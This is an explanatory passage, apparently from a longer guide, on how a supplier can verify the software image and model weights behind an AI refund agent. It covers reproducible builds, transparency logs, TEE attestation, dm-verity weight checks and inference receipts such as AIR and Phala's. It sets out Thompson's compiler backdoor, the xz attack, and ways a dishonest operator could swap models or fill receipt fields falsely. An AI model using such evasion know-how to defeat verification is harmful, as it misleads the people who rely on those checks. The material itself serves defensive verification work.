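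The strictest rule is to register a new digest for every release. The supplier then knows exactly which image it is dealing with and can look for tests of that image. But this delays urgent fixes, which can't go into service until the registry has approved them and suppliers have fetched the new entries. The registry also has to accept both the old and new digests while the shop updates its servers. If it doesn't withdraw the old digest afterward, the shop can keep running the flawed image and pass every check.

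The registry could instead name an approved signer and accept any image that the signer has signed, which lets urgent fixes go out immediately. But the supplier no longer knows in advance which program will run, and anyone who steals the signing key can replace the agent completely. If the shop signs its own images, the signature shows only that the shop approved the change, which the supplier probably assumed already. A signature from an outside reviewer gives the supplier more assurance but brings back some of the delay.

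A range of versions, such as "2.3 or later", stops the shop from going back to releases with known flaws. But a version number is a label, like a tag, so someone still has to sign a statement that links each number to a digest. An open-ended range also accepts future releases that nobody has examined. A range is therefore most useful as an extra condition on releases signed by an approved signer.

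A registry could combine these rules by listing every release's digest with the dates it was valid, and accepting a signed emergency release for a few days before it appears on the list. If suppliers save the digest they saw with each offer, they can later identify which release made the offer.

Lu and colleagues point out that any change to the image makes sealed data unreadable, so a new release couldn't use a private key that the old one had sealed. The shop could register a new K with each release, which would tie each key to a single image, but suppliers would have to accept a new key every time. If K stays the same, the shop needs something like a key service to pass the private key to the new image, and suppliers have to trust whoever controls that service.

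## What do reproducible builds and public logs add to a matching hash?

A supplier who has matched the refund agent's image to D knows that the image is the one the shop registered, but not what the program inside does. Much of a typical image consists of compiled programs, which are long lists of processor instructions. Source code, the text programmers write, is far easier to read, but the shop could publish harmless source code and register an image built from something else. Comparing digests wouldn't expose this. A reproducible build lets the supplier check that the image with digest D was built from the published source. A public log makes it hard for the shop to secretly give one supplier a different image from everyone else's.

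### Building the same file twice

According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical files. The build environment includes the compiler, which turns source code into a program, and the versions of any other software that the build uses. If the refund agent's image is reproducible, the supplier can read the source, build the image itself and compare the digest with D, so it no longer has to trust the shop's build machine. If the virtual machine's software is reproducible too, the supplier can calculate its expected measurements in the same way.

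Most software doesn't build identically by default. These are the usual causes:

| What varies | How it changes the output | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A tool writes today's date into the program or its manual | Give every tool the same date, often through a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH |
| File order | Another machine lists the same files in a different order, and the archive keeps that order | Sort the files before packing them |
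| Build path | The compiler records the folder it worked in | Use a fixed folder, or remove the path and search the output for traces of it |
| Dependencies | The build downloads whichever version of a library is newest | List exact versions and hashes, and block everything else |
| Machine details | The program records the number of processor cores or the system version | Fix these values or leave them out |

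In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) measured how common some of these causes are. They made 709,816 package builds from old versions of nixpkgs, the software collection behind the Linux system NixOS. Of the differing packages they could analyse, 14.8% contained a build date. Environment variables and random build identifiers each appeared in 2.2%, and details of the machine in 1.3%. Their automatic search explained only 19.7% of the cases in total, so most differences had some other cause.

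A change to one tool can affect whether thousands of packages are reproducible. In 2020, an update to pip, the standard installer for Python packages, changed how it compiled files. The share of reproducible Python packages in nixpkgs dropped to 6.01%, then recovered to 98.28% by April 2023.

It is reasonable to reject a build even over a date, because a checker who finds two different files has to work out whether the difference is harmless. GNU's *Reproducible Builds* notes that this can be difficult even when the cause is only a timestamp or a user name. If every build differed slightly, a backdoor would be harder to notice among the harmless differences.

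### How much software is reproducible

In May 2026, *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian, a widely used version of Linux, must ship reproducible packages. Debian's software now keeps a new package out of the next release if its rebuild service can't reproduce the package, and blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Gevers (2026) says in *Re*, a follow-up from the same team, that there will be some exceptions.

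*reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) reports that 97.2% of the packages for the next release were reproducible on ordinary 64-bit PCs that month, compared with 95.6% for the current release. The figure for the current release's security updates was only 82.7%, though it covers few packages. These results come from rebuilding each package in the environment that Debian recorded when it first built the package. Debian also has a stress test that deliberately varies the environment. Gevers argues that the first, easier test is the one that matters to users, because it checks the files they install.

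NixOS has reached a similar level for its core software. *Reproducing the NixOS Minimal ISO* (Engelen, December 2025) reports reproducing the system's small installation image while building almost everything from source. A few parts, notably the Go programming language's tools, still came from precompiled files. Tor Browser, which hides its users' locations, is also reproducible, but a checker must remove the embedded signatures from some files before comparing them (Tor Project, *Document how to verify reproducibility of build of a mullvad/tor browser release*). An outsider can't recreate those signatures without the project's private key.

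Results are worse for Python, which developers use for much AI software. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a study by Dietrich, Sun and colleagues of 12,180 popular Python package releases. Two automatic rebuilding tools produced files identical to the published ones in only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. The researchers then wrote a program that ignores differences it can show to be harmless. Among rebuilds from equivalent source, it accepted 60.2% for one tool and 78.9% for the other. The program can help someone check whether a package is genuine, but it doesn't help the supplier recreate D, because even a harmless difference changes the digest.

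A whole image may also fail to build identically even when each of its packages usually does. If the refund agent's image contains 100 packages and each has an independent 97% chance of building identically, the chance that all of them do is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The shop can avoid this by installing published package files at fixed versions instead of compiling them. The supplier can then recreate D from the same files, but must trust whoever compiled them.

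Reproducibility can also disappear over time. F-Droid, a collection of open-source Android apps, checks for reproducibility when it publishes an app. In another study that Reproducible Builds describes, researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had passed this check. They could build 83% of them, and 94% of those were still identical. Most of the failures came from missing dependencies. A supplier investigating a two-year-old offer might therefore find that nobody can rebuild the agent that made it, so it's better for someone to rebuild each release when it comes out.

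The supplier doesn't have to do this work itself. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a system in which volunteers build NixOS packages and sign a statement linking the hash of the build recipe to the hash of the result. A server had collected more than 150,000 of these statements. If several unrelated builders get the same hash, an attacker who tampered with the result would have had to compromise all of them, or something they all used.

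### Thompson's compiler attack

Builders often do use the same compiler. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a compiler could add a backdoor that appears in nobody's source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the operating system Unix, described the attack in a lecture:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that the compiler recognises the login program and adds a secret way in.
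2. The attacker adds another change, so that the compiler also recognises its own source code and inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this source and installs the resulting compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both changes from the source.

Anyone who now reads the source of the compiler or the login program will find nothing wrong. But compiling the clean compiler source with the installed compiler produces another infected compiler, which adds the backdoor when it compiles the login program. Reproducible builds don't help if everyone starts with the infected compiler, because they all get the same infected files. Thompson concluded that nobody can trust code they did not entirely create themselves.

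Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, answered this with a test that uses a second, independent compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler, S its published source code, and T another compiler that can compile S. The tester does the following:

1. Compile S with T to get a compiler X.
2. Compile S with X to get a compiler Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

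X and A will usually be different files, because T and A translate the same source into different instructions. But if A has not been tampered with, X and A both do what S describes, so they should produce identical output from the same input. Compiling S with A would then reproduce A, and compiling S with X produces Y, so Y and A should match. If A contains Thompson's backdoor and T does not, Y will not contain it, and Y and A will differ.

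The test needs a compiler that gives the same output every time, which reproducible builds also require. T must not contain the same backdoor, but it can have other bugs or backdoors that don't affect this compilation. An attacker would have to infect every compiler that a tester might choose, which seems much harder than infecting one. A match still doesn't mean that A is safe, since S itself may contain a flaw.

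nzbr's *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS* describes an attempt to remove the need for an existing compiler by building up the system's tools from source, though some ready-made binaries remain. In *Matching Hashes*, 0xB10C (2026) used Nix to build an identical copy of the official release of Bitcoin Core, the main software for running Bitcoin. The project builds that release with a different system, Guix. A fault in only one of the two systems would probably have produced a mismatch, but a backdoor in a compiler that both had inherited could have gone undetected.

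### What the xz backdoor could and couldn't hide

In early 2024, a maintainer using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor in two releases of xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. The attack didn't need an infected compiler. On some systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a particular private key run commands through SSH, the usual program for logging in to a remote machine. Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered it that March while investigating why logins had become slower.

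The attacker had split the backdoor into two parts. The harmful code was in the public source repository, disguised as compressed test files. The altered build script that extracted this code was only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that Linux distributors downloaded. A distributor who rebuilt xz twice from a release archive could have got identical files, each containing the backdoor.

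Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the altered script. But release archives often contain generated files that aren't in the repository, so an unfamiliar build script looked normal. Python packages have the same problem. Reproducible Builds describes VCAligner, a tool by Li, Jiang and colleagues that finds the repository version behind a release by comparing file contents. In their study of 2,984 packages, the usual method of relying on version tags seemed to work for 85%. For the rest, auditors would have had more than 10.3 million repository changes to examine. VCAligner reduced that to under 65,000, still a lot for people to read.

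A tester could also have built xz once from the archive and once from the repository, then compared the programs. This would have worked only if the tester was building a Debian or RPM package for 64-bit Linux PCs, because the script didn't add the backdoor to other builds.

Neither comparison would have shown that the test files were harmful, since they were the same in both places. If the attacker had also put the build script in the repository, there would have been no difference to find, and someone would have had to read the source and notice what it did. Levsen says that insecure software remains insecure when it builds reproducibly.

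### Signed records of a build

When nobody can reproduce an image, a signed record of how it was built is the next best evidence. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for such records, which it calls provenance. For the refund agent, the build service would sign a record containing D, the source repository's address, the exact source version, and the build service's identity. The supplier checks the signature, confirms that the record contains D, and decides whether it trusts that service and repository.

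At SLSA level 1, the record only has to exist, so the shop could write it by hand. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and keep its signing key away from build scripts, so that the shop can't use a script to forge a record.

Such a record would have made the xz attack harder, because a distributor that accepted only archives built automatically from the repository would have rejected one with an extra script. The attacker would have had to put the script in the repository, where other developers could see it. But distributors would still have to trust the build service, since a compromised service can sign a false record. If the build is reproducible, other people can discover the false record by repeating the build. Provenance and reproducible builds can also be combined, since an independent rebuilder can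 sign a record of its own result.

### Public logs

A supplier can't tell from a signed record whether other suppliers received the same image. Website certificates once had a similar problem. In 2011, an intruder broke into the Dutch company DigiNotar and issued valid certificates for Google's websites, and attackers used one to spy on people in Iran. Google had no list of all the certificates issued in its name. Certificate Transparency, developed in response to such incidents, records certificates in public logs. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari now reject a new certificate unless it comes with signed promises from log operators to list it. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

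Sigstore does something similar for software. A developer or an automated build signs a file with a temporary key, and Sigstore issues a certificate linking that key to an email address or a build process. Its log, Rekor, records the signature and the file's digest. If someone steals a developer's account and signs a false release, the developer can find the entry in the log.

These logs use Merkle trees, so a checker can confirm that an entry is present without downloading the whole log. Suppose a log uses the earlier toy hash for image digests and has four entries, 27, 64, 15 and 85, where 64 is the refund agent's D. The log joins the entries in pairs to make 2764 and 1585, then squares each number and takes the remainder after dividing by 97, which gives 73 and 22. It then hashes 7322 the same way to get the root, 75, and signs it.

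To prove that D is in the log, the operator sends the supplier 27 and 22. The supplier hashes 27 with its own D to get 73, then hashes 73 with 22 to get 75, which matches the signed root. If the shop had sent the altered image with digest 54, the same steps would have given 86 and then 24, and the supplier would have rejected it.

A real log with 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, entries works in the same way with SHA-256. Like the disk with about a million blocks, it has 20 levels of pairs. The supplier needs one neighbouring hash from each level, which comes to

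20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes.

The verifier also needs the signed root and the entry's position, which determines which hash goes on the left in each pair. Doubling the size of the log adds only 32 bytes to the proof. A similar proof shows that a newer root contains everything under an older one, so the operator can't quietly delete or change an entry.

Suppose the shop wants to give one supplier a special build that copies that supplier's confidential prices. The supplier's software rejects any image without a proof that its digest is in the log, so the shop has to list the special build publicly. Another supplier or an outside researcher can then see an unexplained release and ask for its source. But if nobody monitors the log, which could easily happen with a small shop that has a dozen suppliers, the special build will pass every check. A shop that releases ten builds a day could also hide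 the special one among them.

A dishonest log operator could show the targeted supplier a separate version of the log, with its own signed root. Each version would be internally consistent, so the supplier couldn't detect this alone. It would need to compare roots with other suppliers, or accept only roots that independent witnesses had also signed. If the shop instead puts the harmful code in the normal build, set to run for only one customer, everyone will see the same digest. Finding that code requires reading the source or analysing the compiled program.

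### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses a public log in an AI service for ordinary customers. Apple Intelligence handles some requests on the user's phone or computer and sends more demanding ones to servers that Apple calls Private Cloud Compute. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. The process is roughly as follows:

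1. Apple builds a release and adds its measurements to an append-only log.
2. A server starts the release and produces a signed attestation containing its measurements and a public key.
3. The user's device checks the attestation and confirms that the log lists those measurements.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that have passed the check can read it.

The device therefore enforces the rule itself, so the user doesn't have to understand hashes. To run a special version that reads one person's requests, Apple or an intruder at Apple would have to add that version to the log or get around the device's checks.

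Apple's tools let researchers inspect the releases listed in the log, check the log's consistency, download the software and run it on a Mac, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. AppleInsider's *apple offers private cloud compute up for a security probe* reports that the Mac version has "minor modifications" so that it can run locally. Researchers can also use it to test requests, but with demonstration models.

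Apple publishes source code for only some of the system. SecurityWeek lists four components: CloudAttestation, which validates the servers' attestations; Thimble, which enforces the log check on the user's device; splunkloggingd, which filters the servers' logs so they don't disclose private data; and srd_tools, which runs the research environment. Techstrong IT notes that the code has a limited-use licence. For the rest of the server software, including most of the operating system and applications, outsiders get only the compiled images. They can confirm that an image matches the log and analyse its instructions, but they can't rebuild the whole release from source. Signal, by contrast, publishes code that outsiders can rebuild to check its enclaves.

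A company may also publish a software image only after putting it into use. In its original announcement, which ComputerBase reproduces, Apple promised to release each image within 90 days of adding it to the log, or once the relevant software updates were available if that was sooner. A device could therefore send data to a server running a release that no outsider had examined. The log entry would still commit Apple to that exact release, so a researcher who later found a backdoor in it could show that Apple had listed the release. The risk of exposure is a strong deterrent for a company with Apple's reputation, but exposure wouldn't recover the data.

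Apple also designs the servers and their chips, writes the device's software and runs the log. Outsiders can rely less on Apple by keeping copies of the log and studying the software images, but they can't inspect the servers in Apple's data centres in the same way. I think the system protects against a secret software change much better than an ordinary privacy promise does, but it is rather less effective against a flaw that Apple and the researchers have all missed.

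### Why weights are different

A model's weights can go in a public log as easily as a container image can. If the registry logs W, the shop can't give one supplier a different fingerprint without risking discovery. But the weights usually can't be rebuilt from source.

Reproducing a model's weights would mean repeating its training, and most developers don't publish all the data they use. Even with the data, a large model would cost too much for most suppliers to train. An identical result would also require the same random numbers, the same order of examples, and software and hardware that round every calculation in the same way. A tiny difference early in training affects every later step, so a second run would almost certainly produce different weights and a different hash, even if nobody had done anything wrong.

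An exact rebuild of a model would also reveal less about its behavior than a rebuild of ordinary software does. A programmer can read the refund agent's source and find the line that limits refunds to €500. The training code for the agent's model has no such line for most of what the model has learned. It describes how to adjust billions of numbers, and a reader can't work out from it how the model will respond to an unusual complaint. The supplier can use W to find tests of exactly those weights, but it has to rely on those tests to learn what the model does.

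Some changes made after training are easier to check, such as simple rounding of each weight to 8 bits. If the shop publishes the tool and settings it used, anyone with the original weights can repeat the calculation and compare the digest of the result with that of the shop's file. A match would confirm that the shop's file is a quantised copy of W, but the supplier would still need to test whether the rounding had changed the model's refund decisions.

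## How is the model itself tied to the container and to each answer?

The attestation report and the digest D can show the supplier which program runs the refund agent, but not which weights the program uses. How the supplier can find that out depends on where the weights are. If the shop runs the model on its own server, the agent's virtual machine can check the weights against W while loading them. If the agent sends its questions to another company's API, the weights are on a machine that the shop's attestation doesn't cover.

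### Checking weights as they load

A TEE measures the software that a virtual machine starts with. The weights usually load afterwards, from a disk that the machine's owner controls, so the launch measurement doesn't include them. The shop could pack them into the virtual machine's image, but it would have to rebuild and distribute hundreds of gigabytes after every small change to the program. A lighter solution is to put a short fingerprint of the weights in the measured settings, along with software that rejects any data that doesn't match the fingerprint.

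As with the container's disk, the software can use a Merkle tree to check each block of the weights as it reads it. Suppose the model takes up 400 GB and the shop divides it into blocks of 4 MB:

400,000 MB / 4 MB = 100,000 blocks.

If the tree joins hashes in pairs, 16 levels cover only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 blocks, so it needs 17, which cover up to 131,072. The proof for a block needs one hash from each level, which comes to

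17 × 32 bytes = 544 bytes,

and the 32-byte root commits to all 400 GB. The registry can use this root as W.

Tinfoil (2026) describes how the company does this for the models it hosts. Its tool, Modelwrap, downloads a specific version of a model from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. It packs the files into a read-only disk image and computes the root. Whenever the program that runs the model reads from this disk, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity checks each block against the root. If a block doesn't match, the program gets an error instead of the data.

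Each hash in Tinfoil's tree covers 128 hashes below it, instead of two as in the tree above. The blocks are only 4 KB, so a 400 GB model has about 100 million of them, but four levels are enough because 128⁴ is about 268 million. Each hash is 32 bytes, so a group of 128 fills exactly one 4,096-byte block. Storing the tree therefore adds roughly 1/128 to the size of the model, which agrees with the 0.8% that Tinfoil measured.

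Preparing the 554 GB Kimi K2 took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, but Tinfoil has to do this only once per version. Loading from a fast disk took about 80% longer with dm-verity's checks. Once the weights are in the graphics processor's memory, dm-verity has nothing left to check, so it doesn't slow down the answers.

The TEE's report must also cover the root. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes a public configuration file that lists the root, the container images and the version of the virtual machine. The file's hash is on the kernel's command line, which the launch measurement covers, and the startup software checks that the file on disk matches this hash. If the file names each container image by digest, one measurement fixes both D and W.

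For a public model, the supplier can download the same files, run Modelwrap and compare roots. For a private model, the supplier can confirm that the root hasn't changed since an earlier check, but it needs someone with access to the weights to say which model the root belongs to. Both sides have to compute the root the same way, because a root computed from 4 KB blocks of a disk image won't match one computed from 4 MB blocks of the bare files.

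These checks apply only to data read from that disk. They don't stop a program from downloading other weights, adding a LoRA, or rounding the weights to 8 bits after reading them. Rounding would produce a different model with the same root. The supplier can rule this out only if it or someone it trusts has examined the program and settings behind D.

### Who published the weights

A developer's signature can show where the weights came from, which a matching root does not. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for such signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The signer hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest once. The manifest can include configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. This is useful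 because the same weights can give different answers with a different tokenizer.

The signature is a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model. The developer can sign with an ordinary key, a company certificate, or one of Sigstore's temporary keys. NVIDIA says it signs every model in its NGC catalogue this way.

Tinfoil objects that a signature protects the weights only at the moment somebody checks it, because a dishonest machine owner can change the disk afterwards. The shop can combine the two methods by verifying the developer's signature when it builds the disk image and then using dm-verity to check every read against the root hash.

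Signing doesn't make a model safe. OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) notes that people can't find malicious code in a model just by looking at its weights. It presents the signing format as a chain of custody for models, data sets and agent workflows.

### Why the graphics processor needs its own report

Large models run on graphics processors, which the main processor's report doesn't cover. Without further protection, the machine's owner could let dm-verity check every block and then overwrite the weights in the graphics processor's memory. Recent Nvidia processors have a protected mode and can sign their own report with a key that Nvidia certifies. This report covers the chip's firmware and mode but doesn't contain a hash of the weights, so the link to W still depends on the software that loaded them.

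The supplier also needs to know that both reports come from the machine that is answering. Phala, which sells access to models in TEEs, warns that a genuine report from a graphics processor doesn't by itself tie that processor to the TEE serving the request. A shop could own one protected processor, show that processor's report to everybody, and run the model on unprotected ones.

In Tinfoil, the virtual machine verifies each Nvidia graphics processor's report at startup and stops if the report fails or the protected mode is off. A client that accepts the virtual machine's measurement can therefore conclude that this check took place. In Omega, the client itself checks a hash of the graphics processor's report. Tinfoil's approach gives the client less to do, but the client learns only that the graphics processor passed at startup. If Nvidia announced a flaw in the firmware a week later, the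 main report would look the same.

Verification software can also be flawed. In May 2026, *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests several of these services every day, noted that Phala's verification software read the tokens from Nvidia's and Intel's checking services without verifying their signatures. Anyone able to substitute a token could have made the software accept false evidence.

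Protection slows a graphics processor mainly when data moves between it and the main processor, because the two have to encrypt what they exchange. This probably explains much of why the slowdown in Tinfoil's Blackwell tests varied so widely with the software and the load. A large service with many simultaneous customers might hardly slow down, while a shop with one refund agent on its own server could see a slowdown near the high end of the range.

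### When the model is behind an API

Many agents have no weights to check because they send their questions to a model company's API. If the refund agent does this, attesting its container confirms only the API's address and the name of the model it requests. The encrypted connection would show that the server holds a certificate for that address, but not which weights produced the answer.

The shop can't close this gap alone. The model company would have to supply one of three things:

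| What the company supplies | What it would show | What the supplier still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of its own servers | The servers run software that loads only W | The chip makers and the software that the company runs |
| A signed answer | The company states that a named model gave this answer | The company's word |
| A proof of inference | The answer came from a computation on W | The mathematics and the code that checks the proof |

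Tinfoil uses the first method inside its own service. Customers connect to a router in a TEE, and the router passes their requests to other TEEs that run the models. Before it uses a model server, the router does the following:

1. It verifies the server's hardware-signed report.
2. It finds the latest release in that model's public repository and checks that a transparency log lists it.
3. It compares the server's measurement with the one in the release.
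4. It accepts only connections that use the key in the server's report.

The refund agent could do the same. If the program in image D refused to send questions to any server that failed these checks, a supplier who had verified D wouldn't need to contact the model company.

The supplier should still look closely at the rule that the program enforces, because the router's measurement fixes the repository that supplies each model but not the release. The router accepts the latest release from that repository, so Tinfoil could release new weights without changing the measurement. The release would appear in the public log, so Tinfoil couldn't hide it, but a supplier who wants exactly W would have to check the release as well. The shop could instead write W into the agent's program, but would then have to issue a new image whenever the model changed.

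Signed answers are much cheaper because they don't need special hardware. The model company could sign the model's name together with hashes of the request and the answer. Sharif proposes a more ambitious design in which developers sign the weights, tie signing keys to particular running copies of a model, and sign each output. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force for discussion.

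A plain signature adds little for a supplier who distrusts the company itself, because a dishonest company could sign a false model name. But it would help considerably against resellers, because one that secretly used a cheaper model couldn't produce the original developer's signature on the answer. If the developers whose models Zhang and colleagues tested had signed their answers, customers could have detected swaps without statistics.

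### A receipt for each answer

Attestation describes how a server is set up. To connect this with one particular answer, the software has to sign a record each time it answers. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a format for such records. AIR is also an Internet-Draft, and it comes from a single company, Cyntrisec. The program in the TEE signs each receipt with Ed25519, and a receipt usually takes up less than a kilobyte. It has 16 required fields and two optional ones:

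| Fields | Contents | What a checker can do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, model version | Text that the operator chose | Nothing beyond reading them |
| Model hash; hashing method (optional) | A hash of the model's files and how the program computed it | Compare the hash with W |
| Request hash, response hash | Hashes of the question and the answer | Recompute them from its own copies |
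| Attestation document hash | A hash of the TEE's signed report | Obtain the report, verify it and hash it |
| Enclave measurements | A copy of the registers in that report | Compare the copy with the report |
| Nonce (optional) | A random number from the checker | Confirm that it matches |
| Issuer, time, receipt number | Who issued the receipt and when | Refuse unknown issuers, old receipts and duplicates |
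| Policy version, sequence number, running time, peak memory | Bookkeeping | Look for oddities |
| Security mode | "Production" or "evaluation" | Reject "evaluation", but give no credit for "production" |
| Format | A fixed value that identifies AIR version 1 | Reject anything else |

The program writes all of these fields, including the copy of the measurements. The hardware signs only the separate attestation report, which contains the original measurements and should also contain the key that signs the receipts. A dishonest program could copy W from a settings file into the model hash while running a cheaper model, and the receipt's format and signature would still be valid. Tsyrulnikov states that the model hash doesn't prove that the program loaded those files, and that the other two hashes don't prove that the model gave that answer to that question.

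Receipts therefore depend on the earlier checks. The model hash is good evidence if the supplier knows that the measured program loads weights only through dm-verity and signs only what the model returns. Even then, the hash identifies the files, not the numbers the processor used, so rounding the weights after loading wouldn't change it.

AIR defines three ways to compute the model hash: from one file, from several files joined in a fixed order, or from a manifest of file hashes. It doesn't define a method for Merkle roots, so a program that used Tinfoil's root would have to leave the method blank, and the supplier would need to learn from another source how to reproduce the value.

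Suppose the supplier asks the refund agent for €500 and receives an approval with a receipt. A full check has five steps:

1. Verify the receipt's signature before reading its contents.
2. Obtain the attestation report, confirm that its hash is the one in the receipt, and check the report itself, including the firmware version and debug setting.
3. Confirm that the report contains the key that signed the receipt.
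4. Compare the measurements in the receipt with those in the report, and with the reference values.
5. Compare the model hash with W, and the request and response hashes with the actual messages.

At step 4, the supplier also has to insist on seeing every register that identifies the agent's program. On Intel TDX, two of the registers that may identify the program are optional in AIR, so a dishonest program could leave them out.

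Step 5 is difficult for an outsider. The request that reaches the model includes the shop's system prompt and perhaps its customer records, which the supplier doesn't have, so it can't recompute the request hash. Tsyrulnikov suggests that a later version could hash the user's input, the system prompt and any retrieved documents separately. The agent may also call the model several times before making an offer, but an AIR receipt covers one call, and the format has no way to link receipts for several calls.

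The agent can't sign receipts with K, because AIR requires a key that signs only receipts. The agent would need a second key in its attestation report. The offer signed with K could then include a hash of the receipt to link the offer to it.

A receipt is also weak evidence of timing. Its date comes from the program's own clock, and the report it refers to usually dates from when the program started. Only the party that chose the nonce can use it to tell that the receipt is fresh. An auditor who receives a year of receipts also can't tell whether the shop has left some out. Requiring every receipt to go into a public log could help.

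Publishing receipts could also leak information. If the agent's whole answer is a number between 1 and 10,000, anyone with the receipt can hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. Mixing a secret random value into the hash prevents this, but then only people who have the secret value can check the answer.

AIR is still at the demonstration stage, and Cyntrisec wrote both programs that verify it. Cyntrisec's software can do the full check against the attestation only on AWS's Nitro Enclaves, and the company's test there used a server without a graphics processor. A test on a machine with an Nvidia H100 produced valid receipts, but they cover only the main processor, and AIR's rules forbid presenting them as evidence that the graphics processor was protected.

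### TRACE and Phala's receipts

Two other kinds of record overlap with AIR. They differ in what one record covers and in how much it reveals about the model:

| | AIR | TRACE | Phala |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record covers | One call to a model | An agent's activity under a policy | One call through Phala's gateway |
| Evidence about the model | A hash of its files | Its name, version and a digest of its weights | The requested name and the gateway's check of the model server |
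| Hashes of the request and answer | Yes | Not in the published example | Yes |
| Stage in 2026 | Demonstration | Developer preview | Commercial service |

OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, developed the TRACE specification with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that OPAQUE had contributed TRACE to the foundation. The example record in *TRACE v0.1* contains the agent's identity, the model, a hardware measurement, a hash of the policy, the type of data, a hash of the tool calls, and a verifier's verdict, which AIR leaves to a separate document. TRACE would therefore suit an auditor who wants to know which rules the refund agent was following when it used its tools, but the supplier couldn't use the example record to confirm one particular offer.

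That example puts the name Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a digest of weights next to a measurement from an AMD processor, so a reader could easily mistake the name and digest for measurements when they are only assertions. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so an agent on a customer's server would normally use the API and have no weights file to hash. The AMD measurement would cover the agent's virtual machine, but the weights digest would be whatever the agent's software had written there. For an open model on the same server, the software could compute the digest while loading the weights, which would make the field much more meaningful.

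In favour of such records, OPAQUE fairly points out that having an open model's weights doesn't prove that an approved model ran unmodified. It is unclear how many organisations use TRACE. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. The project's governance also seems unsettled. The Linux Foundation said that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, would host the technical work, but according to Infosecurity Magazine, the foundation and OPAQUE later removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements.

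Phala's receipts come from a gateway that runs in a TEE and passes requests to model servers, many of which belong to other companies. Phala's *Receipts and sessions* explains that the gateway signs each receipt with a key that its attestation report covers. The receipt lists events in order, which according to Phala include hashes of the request as received and as forwarded, and of the answer as received and as returned. A customer can compare these hashes to see whether the gateway changed the request or the answer, though a harmless change of format would also alter a hash.

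The gateway doesn't run the model, so the receipt contains only the gateway's statement that it checked the server that does. The receipt links to a longer record with the evidence for this statement, which Phala tells auditors to examine. There, each claim about the server has the status "asserted", "refuted" or "unknown", and its source shows whether it rests on hardware or on someone's word. Phala describes the origin of the model's weights as "not generally proven". A valid receipt may therefore show that an attested server answered a request for a named model without showing that the server used W.

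The gateway's own report also combines information from the processor with information from software. The processor signs a value that commits to the customer's nonce and the gateway's keys, and its registers cover the gateway's configuration. The report also names a source repository and version, but Phala warns customers not to base their trust on these labels, because the gateway's software supplies them.

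A receipt also doesn't guarantee that an attested model gave the answer. Phala has documented a default setting under which its gateway issued receipts even for requests it sent to unattested servers. On Phala's current TEE-only service, the gateway forwards a request only if the server passes its check. Most customers probably won't notice the difference because, according to Phala's *Verify a Response*, ordinary programs don't check the receipts. Checking them requires Phala's verification software or a special proxy.

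### Who offers this evidence today

The companies that sell this kind of evidence, including Tinfoil, Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, mostly serve models whose weights are public. Between them, they have listed OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi. Tinfoil claims it has seen no other provider offer as strong a guarantee about weights as its own.

In the May 2026 results of *Is private inference real yet?*, an outside registry, only one of 22 listings passed every automatic check required for its type of service. Many of the others failed because a server timed out, a model was no longer available, or the test couldn't obtain the evidence. The automatic test verified nothing at Tinfoil, for example, but the registry's manual review, which also looked for back doors and secret upgrades, gave Tinfoil the higher of the two grades it awarded.

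More seriously, several models hosted by Phala ran on a development version of the operating system that let the operator log in remotely. The script that installed the operator's login key was part of the measured software, so the attestation was accurate even though the operator had access. A customer would have discovered this only by reading the measured software.

The registry also reports a live model swap on 5 May 2026. A program that checks NEAR AI's evidence had requested DeepSeek-V3.1, but the evidence named a Qwen model. The service may have been redirecting requests for a model it had retired, which wouldn't necessarily be dishonest. The program caught the swap because it compared the two names, a step that is easy to forget once the signatures and measurements have passed.

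Among companies that train their own models, Cohere lets customers attest the servers it hosts for them, and Apple attests the servers behind Apple Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to give ordinary API customers an attested hash of the weights behind GPT, Claude or Gemini. They could do so without revealing the weights, because nobody can recover a model from its hash. Customers could then see every change of weights, including a temporary switch to a quantised copy at busy times. Some developers may prefer to be able to make such changes without customers knowing.

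A shop that wants to let its suppliers check W therefore has to build its refund agent on an open model, and either host that model in a TEE or rent it from one of these services. If the shop prefers a leading closed model, it can prove which API the agent calls, but its suppliers have to trust the developer for the rest.

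## Can a provider prove which model answered without trusted hardware?

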